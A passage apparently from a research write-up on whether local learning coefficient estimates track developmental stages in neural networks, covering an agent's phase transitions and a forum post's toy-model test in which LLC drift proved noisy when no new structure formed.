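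The phases are easy to recognize from the agent's movements, so this is a useful check that the estimate responds to a known change in a very different setting. It provides little evidence about the doubtful boundaries in the transformers, because both transitions are visible from drops in regret without the LLC, and neither involves a falling estimate like those in LM3, LR3 and LR4.

### When nothing is forming

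A measure of development should also change little when no new structure forms. A 2026 forum post describes a test of this on a toy network that compresses several features into two dimensions. Of 20 runs that differed only in their seed, only about a quarter had a clear plateau followed by a jump in the effective rank of the weights, which measures how many dimensions the network uses. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC estimate was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

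The test then used a different feature sparsity, at which the network kept only two features and no jump occurred. The LLC estimate drifted about three times as much over training as at the usual sparsity. The post concludes that the LLC is too noisy to measure progress on its own and should be used only to confirm other measurements.

This result suggests that not every rise or fall in an LLC curve is a sign of new structure. It is less relevant to where stage boundaries belong, because the test compared total drift and didn't look for plateaus. The post also gives no sampler settings, so we can't tell whether the drift came from the network or from a sampler that suited one sparsity better than the other.
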